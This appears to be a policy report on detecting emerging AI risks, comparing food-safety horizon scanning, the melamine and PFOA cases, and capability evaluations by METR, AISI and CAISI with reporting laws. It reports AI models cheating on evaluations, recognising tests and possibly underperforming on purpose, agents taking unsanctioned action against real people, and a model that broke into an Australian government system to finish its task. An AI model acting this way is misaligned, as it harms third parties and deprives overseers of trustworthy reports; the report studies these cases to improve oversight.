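
- **Allergies.** Validated methods cannot predict most allergic reactions to such proteins.
- **Toxicology.** Current guidance does not cover how stable the unfamiliar components are, or whether they break down into harmful substances.
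- **Nutrition.** The proteins might unbalance a diet, for example by changing how well the body absorbs nutrients.

EFSA could not close the signal for either of its usual reasons, because its existing methods did not cover the problem and no member state was working on it. The signal stopped at the step where staff look for partners.

The signal's status has since become confusing. In its June 2026 report, EFSA moved the signal to a list headed "Actions already implemented". The actions were the planned mapping of experts and a procurement that includes the topic, neither of which supplies a missing method. EFSA's annual report for 2025, approved in July 2026, still describes the signal as ongoing.

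Only part of this signal concerns food. The three gaps matter if such a protein enters food or feed. Biosecurity authorities are the ones to assess whether the software that DNA suppliers use can catch a harmful design, but EFSA does not name one in its updates. EFSA has found security partners before. When it raised the issue of deliberate attacks on the food supply, Bottex reported interest from Europol and the Commission's health security unit, and EFSA later chose agroterrorism as the scenario for its 2026 crisis exercises.

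### Handing a signal to another body

EFSA's referrals tend to be vague. At the June 2026 meeting, the experts wanted the European Environment Agency to follow up on pesticides in clouds, and recommended "engagement" with the European Medicines Agency on insects that could carry vaccines to wildlife. The minutes list no responsible person or date for either referral, though the environment agency did have a representative at the meeting.

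The Dutch platform is more precise. Its experts place each signal in one of eight classes, and the class determines who hears about it. A possible risk that is not acute goes to a coordinating group of the two ministries and NVWA, which decides on the follow-up and makes sure it happens. If there are grounds for enforcement, the signal goes to NVWA. A serious and acute risk goes straight to NVWA's enforcement staff or the national coordinators for infectious disease, with a copy to the coordinating group.

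Even there, a handover can be hard to trace. The platform's chemical experts considered whether high cocoa prices would lead to fraud. They saw only one realistic danger, salmonella in rejected batches, so they passed the signal to the microbiology group and closed it in their own group. Cocoa is not among the six signals the microbiology group assessed in 2025. The microbiology group may have dealt with it earlier or may still be working on it, but an outsider cannot tell.

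For AI, a workable rule is that the sender stays responsible for a signal until a named person in the receiving body accepts it in writing and gives a date for a first answer. The sender should write down the question it wants answered, because a receiver can accept a topic such as "AI and biology" without committing to anything. If the receiver refuses, or does not reply within perhaps two weeks, a senior official has to assign the signal. If only part of the signal belongs elsewhere, the sender passes on that part and keeps the rest. Under this rule, EFSA would have kept the three food gaps and asked a particular biosecurity authority about the screening software.

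Some signals fall within the remit of more than one agency. EU law requires EFSA to carry out joint risk assessments with other agencies for serious cross-border health threats, and *2024 crisis preparedness training* (EFSA, 2024) describes a workshop where EFSA's senior managers practised this. An AI regulator and a financial regulator could assess AI-driven fraud jointly in the same way.

### Which body should host the system

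Horizon scanning has no standard host institution. The exercises that the OECD reviewed ranged from those run by single government units to international initiatives. For AI, the main candidates are a safety institute, a market regulator and an international panel.

| Host | Access | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US CAISI | Has its own testers, but relies largely on agreements with developers | Belongs to a government and needs the developers' goodwill | Tests and advises |
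| Market regulator, such as the FCA or the EU AI Office | Can demand information from the companies it supervises | Usually protected from those companies by law, but may have earlier decisions to defend | Can enforce rules within its field |
| International panel, such as the UN's | Works mainly from published evidence | Members serve in a personal capacity and represent no government | None over companies or states |

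The UN panel has 40 members, will issue updates and thematic briefs through the year, and has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This makes it a good source for the slow scan, but it is poorly suited to running the fast search, which often has to examine a model before release. The FCA is well placed to notice AI tools changing how people handle money, but it has no reason to test whether a model can help design a toxin.

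A safety institute is the best host of the three because new capabilities are the trigger that takes the most specialist skill to detect. Its weakness is that a developer that dislikes a finding can be slower to share the next model, so the institute needs a legal right to test. Sector regulators could act as its nodes, watching for wider reach and more vulnerable targets, with a duty to answer when the institute sends them a signal.

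### Should the same people assess and decide?

The Dutch platform and the Swedish council separate assessing risks from choosing measures, as EU food law does. This shields the science from politics and lets assessors report a weak signal early, because doing so does not commit the government to an expensive measure. The Dutch platform also includes experts from the food industry, who know things about production that officials do not, and their presence is easier to defend when somebody else chooses the measures. This advantage matters especially for AI, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them, so an AI regulator will need similar help.

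One argument against separating assessment from decision-making is that it allows people to drop signals. In June 2026 EFSA did not consider gene-drive organisms further, because it saw them as mainly a matter for risk managers. These organisms are engineered to spread a gene through a wild population. Separation also requires two sets of people who understand the evidence, and few people can interpret a test of a frontier model. A decision-maker without such staff has to accept the assessment on trust or ignore it.

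Delay is the other common objection, but the evidence for it is mixed. A Dutch signal about trichlorophenol in cattle urine dates from 2023 but did not reach the coordinating group until August 2025. The signal was still with the experts during that time, so merging the two groups might not have saved much time. A separate assessor can also work fast. When the toxin cereulide contaminated infant formula, EFSA completed a rapid risk assessment during the crisis despite limited toxicological data.

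The separation between assessors and risk managers therefore seems worth keeping for AI, with two changes to EFSA's version. When a signal is a matter for risk managers, assessors should pass it on under the handover rule and never close it for that reason. They also need a direct emergency route to whoever can restrict a model, like the Dutch one for acute risks.

### Staff and money

Few public figures exist on what such units cost. Georgiev and colleagues give neither a budget nor a staff number for EFSA's work. Eleven people wrote their report, and seven EFSA staff attended the June 2026 meeting of national experts. These numbers suggest a small core team, though they don't measure how much of their time the work takes. The team draws on a much larger group that it does not employ. The network of national experts alone covers 28 countries and has 13 observer institutions. The Dutch platform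 likewise relies on experts from public institutes and companies, and held seven meetings in 2025.

An AI regulator cannot borrow people on that scale. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The regulator would have to hire most of its testers and pay for their computing, so a budget based on EFSA's core team would be far too small.

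## Finding signals by testing AI models

Most laboratory testing of food and water is targeted, meaning that a chemist picks a substance in advance and measures how much of it a sample contains. This is cheap and precise. In non-target testing, the chemist starts with a sample, or with an animal that has fallen ill, and works out which substances are present. This takes longer, and much of what the chemist finds is not useful.

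Most capability evaluations are targeted, meaning that testers choose a dangerous ability to look for and write tasks that require it. The melamine case shows how a targeted test can fail, and the case of a tyre chemical shows what an untargeted search can find.

### Melamine

Buyers of milk and wheat gluten pay for protein, which laboratories usually estimated by measuring nitrogen and multiplying it by a fixed factor (6.38 for milk). Melamine, a chemical used to make plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen. One gram of it in a litre of milk raises the protein estimate by about 4.3 grams (0.667 × 6.38) without adding any protein. Ordinary milk has roughly 32 grams of protein per litre, so one gram of melamine per litre is enough to hide the loss when a seller replaces an eighth of the milk with water.

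In March 2007 the Canadian manufacturer Menu Foods recalled about 60 million containers of pet food after cats and dogs developed kidney failure. US investigators found melamine in wheat gluten imported from China. The gluten also contained cyanuric acid, a related compound that forms crystals with melamine in the kidneys. Pathologists then re-examined tissue from dogs that died in a 2004 outbreak in Asia, which investigators had blamed on mould toxins, and found the same damage.

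By the summer of 2007, regulators knew about melamine, the motive for adding it and the flaw in the test. EFSA issued a provisional statement on melamine in feed and food that June. Milk sellers had the same motive and milk laboratories used the same test, but testing milk for melamine did not become routine.

Sanlu, one of China's largest dairy companies, began receiving complaints about its infant formula in late 2007, and its own tests had found melamine by the start of August 2008. The company told the city government, which took more than a month to tell the province. The recall came on 11 September, after Fonterra, a part-owner of Sanlu, told the New Zealand government, which raised the matter in Beijing. About 300,000 babies fell ill and six died. Inspectors then found melamine in formula from 22 of the 109 manufacturers they checked.

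The nitrogen test failed because it measured nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, and sellers had a reason to inflate the result. After sellers cheated on the test with pet food, nobody checked its use on milk in time. AI developers have a similar reason to raise test scores, and a model trained to score well may find its own ways of cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When testers discover that a model has cheated on one test, they should check every other test that scores success in the same way.

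### 6PPD-quinone

In the early 2000s, biologists surveying restored streams around Seattle found coho salmon gasping at the surface, swimming in circles and dying within hours, before spawning. In some streams most of the returning fish died. Investigators ruled out disease, warm water, lack of oxygen and the usual pesticides. In experiments, runoff from a busy road killed healthy salmon but did no harm after passing through soil. A laboratory mixture of the metals and hydrocarbons known to be in runoff did not kill the fish, so the cause was probably a chemical that nobody was measuring.

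Researchers led by the chemist Edward Kolodziej at the University of Washington began to focus on tyres after finding that water in which they had soaked tyre particles killed salmon. The water contained more than 2,000 chemicals, most of them unknown. The team separated the chemicals into portions by their properties, tested each portion on young salmon, discarded the harmless ones and divided the lethal one again. After several rounds, what remained was mostly one unknown substance. Zhenyu Tian, a member of the team, noticed that its formula (C18H22N2O2) resembled that of 6PPD (C18H24N2), which manufacturers add to tyres to protect the rubber from ozone. The researchers exposed pure 6PPD to ozone, obtained the unknown substance, now called 6PPD-quinone, and confirmed that it killed salmon.

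Researchers published the finding in December 2020, about two decades after the first surveys. A targeted test for the additive 6PPD would have missed the danger, because the lethal substance forms only when 6PPD reacts with ozone. AI testers face the same difficulty when a model gains an ability from tools that users attach to it.

The search succeeded because the harm was quick and easy to reproduce, so testing each portion of water gave a clear result within a day. This method would not have worked for a chemical that causes cancer after thirty years.

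### Non-target screening and stored samples

Chemists can also look for hazardous chemicals without waiting for fish to die. In non-target screening, a mass spectrometer measures the masses of the molecules in a sample so precisely that software can narrow down their formulas. Chemists compare the data with libraries of known substances, or look for peaks in the data that grow from year to year. Many peaks remain unidentified, and some chemicals never show up because preparing the sample removes them.

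The recordings stay useful for years because, when someone identifies a new contaminant, chemists can search them to see where it already occurred and since when. NORMAN, a network of laboratories and authorities that began as an EU project in 2005, collects the recordings in a shared archive. In a pilot published in 2018, eight laboratories searched recordings of water samples from 14 countries on three continents and found that bisphenol S, a common substitute for bisphenol A, was widespread. The Seattle team similarly found 6PPD-quinone in runoff extracts stored from earlier storms.

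### How a capability evaluation works

METR, an American research nonprofit, publishes the best-known measure of AI capability, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind the measure.

Testers begin by choosing tasks. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Testers then give the model tools through a program called a scaffold, which lets it run commands and see the results. They adjust the scaffold on a few practice tasks so that the model does not fail for trivial reasons. The model then makes six attempts at each task in a separate set, within limits on time and tokens, the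 fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The human baseline comes from professionals with about five years' experience, who attempt the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR takes the geometric mean of the completion times from their successful attempts, and uses experts' estimates for some tasks. Because these people start with little knowledge of the project, a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new freelancer but less time for someone who already knows the code.

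Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is H × 0.25^(1/β), which is always shorter. Software and several people also check the runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is fast by the standards of food committees but slow when a developer plans to publish a model's weights the following Monday.

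A regulator also needs to decide, before the test, what result will count as a signal. It might decide, for example, to assess any model that completes a certain simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts. A success rate this low can still matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 88% (1 − 0.9^20). Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

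### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model's score depends on how many tokens testers let it use. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Without this limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on company networks, and thinks performance would probably still improve with more.

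Test results also depend on the version of the model. After AISI had published results for Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which completed a range called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before. A regulator should therefore record the exact version tested, the tools and the token limit next to every score, and treat the score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

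That holds only if the successes are genuine. Cheating can inflate a score, and so can a developer's choice of tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. DeepSeek may have picked flattering tests, or the model's training data may have included material close to the public questions. Either way, a regulator needs some tests of its own that it never publishes.

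### When models recognise tests

A model can work out that it is being tested even when the testers try to keep this secret. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Recognising a test is harmless unless the model also changes its behaviour. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This shows that models have the ability, which is a weaker finding than catching one underperforming on purpose unprompted.

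METR looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 before its release. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI reviewed the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist meant to show that the results were not misleading. The review found many cases of cheating, but METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. That conclusion depends on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing and on OpenAI's answers being right. METR expected to need considerable further work for more capable models.

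When a model fails the tests for a signal, testers should read its reasoning and try the task in a setting that looks like ordinary use before closing the signal. If they have enough access, they can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability it had not shown.

### Looking for abilities that nobody has listed

The AI counterpart of non-target screening is open-ended probing. Testers get a model, realistic tools and several days, but no fixed set of tasks, and try to find out what the model can do that would worry a specialist in their field. Hackers and biologists are better suited to this than general testers, but most of the time they will find nothing new.

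Some of this work could be automated, but people probably still need to choose what to look for. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

When testers find a signal, they can narrow down its cause as the Seattle chemists did. If a model completes a dangerous task with web access, a code tool and an expert's hints, testers can remove one of these at a time and run the task again. If the model fails only without the hints, the main danger may be that it makes experts more capable. If it still succeeds without them, many more people could use it to complete the task.

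Evaluators can also find unexpected hazards by reading transcripts, the records of everything a model did during a test. In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents' success rate alone would not have shown this. By late September, AISI had added one form of this behaviour, attacks through the software that a target relies on, to the hazards it tests for. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

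Transcripts can also serve as an archive like NORMAN's. Once testers know what a behaviour looks like, they can search old transcripts for it with little effort. But a transcript shows only what a model did on that occasion, so testers also need to keep the old models and re-test them with new tools. If an old model succeeds at a dangerous task that it failed with older tools, the improvement came from the tools, and restricting the newest model will not contain the ability.

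### What current tests show

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and gathered two years of results in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its newer work includes the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

METR updated its time horizons on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing the technology news site The Information. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee broke the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

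| Test | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon (AISI, May 2026) | Isolated hacking tasks, 80% success, 2.5 million tokens each | Task length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, and two newer models beat the trend | Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, May 2026) | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind leading American models | An overall score can hide a strength in one field |
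| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | 41 browser flaws to exploit, and a 32-step network attack | Scored 32% on the flaws and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Few tests, and a network without defenders |
| Software time horizon (METR, November 2026, in Faisal) | Longer and more open-ended tasks than before | About a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months | Models do worse where success is hard to check |
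| Epoch Capabilities Index (Lee) | Many benchmarks on one scale | GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164, GPT-5.6 Sol 162 | The points have no meaning in terms of harm |

CAISI's scale is the easiest to interpret. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the chance of success. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

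The Kimi K3 study is the most useful example for a regulator to follow because it appeared before the model's weights were due to be published. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the two institutes reported on 23 July. They had time for only a few tests. K3 failed to gain full control of the target program on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models succeeded on 20 on average. However, once inside a small, weakly defended network, K3 could attack it unaided, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

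Regulators can estimate how soon an ability will spread by comparing open-weight models with frontier models. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. A regulator that detects a new hacking ability in a frontier model may therefore have less than half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

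Scores on tests like these are an imperfect guide to performance in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its index. In METR's update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results offer limited reassurance about misuse, because a machine can check the results of many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer.

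Testers increasingly have to supplement scores with information from developers. METR (2026) relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. Although METR approved the final text of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, so a regulator should publish its own wording.

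### Extending a trend

A doubling time lets a regulator estimate when models will reach a threshold. If the time horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(m/d) after m months. In METR's latest figures, H is a working week (taken as 40 hours) and d is 3.6 months. After a year, the horizon would be 40 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 400 hours. It would reach a threshold of a month of work (160 hours) after two doublings, or 7.2 months.

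The starting horizon and the doubling time are both uncertain. METR (2026) noted in March that its suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that this often made a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. The table shows how long models would take to reach a 160-hour horizon under different assumptions, counted from the release of the model whose horizon is the starting point.

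| True horizon at the start | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 10.8 months | 12.9 months |
| 40 hours | 7.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 80 hours | 3.6 months | 4.3 months |

The starting point matters more here than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar result by varying how METR treats human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A regulator should plan for the early end of the range, since preparing a few months too soon does much less harm than preparing too late.

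The trend may also change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress in ability can therefore speed up or slow down even when the doubling time is steady.

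In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason why growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete could speed up as the tasks get longer. Many month-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, so if a model can reliably handle two weeks of work, a team of agents using it might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A regulator whose thresholds are all in hours should test teams of agents as well as single agents.

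### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI test results have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several tests. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition maths problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. Models' robustness to deliberately distorted images improved more slowly than they expected. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at 8.6% and forecasters with strong records at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

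Cotra, who works at METR, also forecast too low, and then perhaps too high. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's middle forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra then raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The horizon of a working week that METR reported in November lies between the two forecasts, but METR had changed its tasks by then and the year was not over.

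Forecasters now disagree most about what the tests mean for real work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They called this "very unexpected". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts are far too high because, at 80% success, horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

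A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the current rate. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. But company staff use AI for messy projects with many goals, while an attacker may need only one checkable success. A regulator worried about misuse should therefore give the benchmark trend more weight than an employer would. The regulator should also record its own forecasts as ranges with dates and score them when the dates arrive, or it will not learn whether its warnings tend to come early or late.

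## Getting signals from the companies that build the models

A regulator's testers usually get access to a model late, and only for a few weeks. The company that built it has run it for months and keeps the records, so its staff are often the first to learn that something is wrong. Chemical companies also often learn about problems before their regulators do, and two of them kept what they knew about one chemical to themselves for decades.

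### What DuPont and 3M knew

PFOA, also called C8, is a long-lasting PFAS chemical. 3M made it, and DuPont used it from 1951 to produce Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared the published research with 39 internal documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained by suing DuPont. The table combines the paper's findings with those the US Environmental Protection Agency set out in a memorandum on its case against DuPont (EPA, 2013).

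| Year | What DuPont learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses | Its chief toxicologist advised handling them "with extreme care" |
| 1970 | C8 was "highly toxic when inhaled" | Kept the finding internal |
| 1978 | Raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common in workers near Teflon as in others | Had the samples retested and adopted the more permissive of two laboratories' ranges for "normal" |
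| 1981 | Of eight babies born to exposed workers, two had eye defects and a third had the chemical in its cord blood | Moved women out of exposed jobs and told staff it knew of no evidence of birth defects |
| 1987 | Tap water near the plant exceeded DuPont's own limit | Did not report the measurements to EPA |
| 1990 | C8 was linked to testicular tumours in rats | Did not publish |
| 1994 | Prostate cancer had possibly increased at a 3M plant | Kept the report confidential |

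The two companies shared their toxicity results. In 1980 they also shared a staff memo that compared C8's toxicity to table salt's. 3M's researchers had found PFOA and a related chemical in fish in the 1970s, according to the review *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*.

These findings were signals, and a regulator could have ordered larger studies. They did not prove that C8 harmed people. Eight pregnancies are too few for that, and DuPont's doctor thought an early review of 31 workers' medical records was also too small.

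The documents came from a lawsuit, so they can't show how common such concealment is. Some of the evidence was also public. 3M's medical director published data on fluorochemicals in workers' blood in 1980, and animal studies published from then on reported liver damage. Gaber and colleagues write that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before public health researchers did. That figure seems to compare the internal findings of 1970 with the first firm public evidence of human disease in 2011, and these are different kinds of knowledge. Their more cautious figure, at least 21 years, is easier to defend.

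### What the law required

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The only exception is for information they know EPA already has.

EPA learned of the 1981 blood results on 6 March 2001, nearly twenty years late, when Bilott sent it copies. In 1997 it had requested "known toxicological information" on PFOA under the plant's waste permit, but DuPont's reply left out the human data. After EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents. In them, EPA found three more studies that it thought the company should have reported, all on rats that had inhaled related chemicals.

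EPA could seek $25,000 for each day of silence until January 1997 and $27,500 for each day after that. For the 1981 results alone, the theoretical maximum was

5,709 × $25,000 + 1,495 × $27,500 = $183,837,500

In 2005 EPA settled all eight counts for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million that DuPont had to spend on research and school science projects. DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*. The $10.25 million was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but it equaled less than four days of DuPont's revenue from the chemical, which was about $1 billion a year.

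EPA accepted so little because it might have lost in court. DuPont was ready to argue that it had already submitted similar data from animals, so the human results were merely confirmatory. If the judge had agreed that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the maximum penalty would have fallen to about $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalties would instead have cut the maximum to $16.6 million.

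The case did affect other companies. EPA reported that industry submitted significantly more risk information after the agency filed the first complaint. Still, section 8(e) leaves the company to decide whether a result is alarming enough to report, and DuPont could defend its silence by disputing what the result meant.

### Registering a study before anyone knows the result

The European Union's 2025 chemicals data law takes that decision away from the company. Under Article 26, a company that commissions a safety study must notify a database at ECHA, the chemicals agency. The notice lists the chemical, the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. The laboratory must file its own notice naming the company. If the study then disappears, the authorities have two records of it and can ask for the results.

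The duty applies from 2 November 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it works. It covers studies for regulatory dossiers and for risk or safety assessments under listed EU laws. Laboratories outside the EU have to file only if an agreement with their country requires it, and member states can exempt defence research.

PFOA would have been a hard case for this rule. DuPont sent some of its workers' samples to an outside contractor, Upjohn Laboratory, which could have filed its own notice if the rule covered that kind of medical monitoring. But much of the toxicity research took place at Haskell Laboratory, which DuPont had founded and funded, so both notices about that research would have come from people who answered to DuPont.

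The penalties are also weaker than they could be. Each member state sets its own, and the lawmakers decided against making market access depend on compliance. Under EU food law, which has a similar duty, a company that fails to notify a study can have its application held up for six months. That delay may deter a company with a product ready to sell more than a fine would.

### A register of AI tests

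An AI version would require the developer and any outside evaluator to register each dangerous-capability test before it begins.

| | EU chemical studies | AI capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company's notice | Chemical, scope, laboratory, planned dates | Model version, capability, tools and token limit, evaluator, planned dates, and the result that would count as a signal |
| Tester's notice | Chemical, scope, planned dates, name of the company | The same details as the company's notice, with the developer's name |
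| Results | Not part of the notice | Both send a summary within 14 days of the planned end, or explain why the test stopped |
| In-house testing | Both notices come from the same company | The head of testing signs a second notice, and the regulator spot-checks the logs |
| Missing notice | Penalties set by each member state | The regulator can delay the model's release |

Suppose a developer hires a firm to test whether a new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The first results are worrying, and the developer cancels the contract after a week. If the law required developers to report only substantial risks, the developer could argue that an unfinished test supports no conclusion. With a register, the regulator sees two notices, an end date and no summary, and asks both parties what happened. If only the evaluator has filed a notice, the regulator has a reason to call the developer.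 Registering in advance what will count as a signal also prevents the developer from choosing the definition of "normal" after seeing the results, as DuPont did with the liver tests.

Developers run automated tests constantly during training, and a notice for every run would send the regulator more than it could review. One notice should cover a planned series of tests of one model version for one capability. Developers could record smaller, exploratory runs in their own logs. Some would be tempted to call a test exploratory to avoid giving notice of it, so developers should have to report at once any result that crosses a threshold set by the regulator, even if the test was not registered.

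A register might also lead companies not to test at all, so as to avoid bad results. To prevent this, the regulator can list the capabilities that every frontier developer must test for before releasing a model or using it widely in-house. The register would then show if a developer had skipped a required area, such as biology.

### What AI companies have to report now

Existing AI laws mostly require reports of incidents, after something has already gone wrong. The first such law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover capable models trained with less computing.

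New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed after the governor signed it in December 2025. The governor objected that the first text would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, borrows some key definitions from California but keeps a much shorter deadline.

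The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
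|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows such a risk has grown | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety incidents, with definitions partly aligned with California's | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
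| AI Act, EU | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

In California, the threshold for "catastrophic" is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*).

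The state laws have no close equivalent of section 8(e). Large developers in California must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state when it discovers a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A developer whose model passed a bioweapons test would have no separate deadline for reporting that result.

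### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure. Early on 19 June it broke into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and looked through system files and source code. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was still looking for the answer to its original question. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

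OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of old training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, another 29 days later, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. These dates come from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

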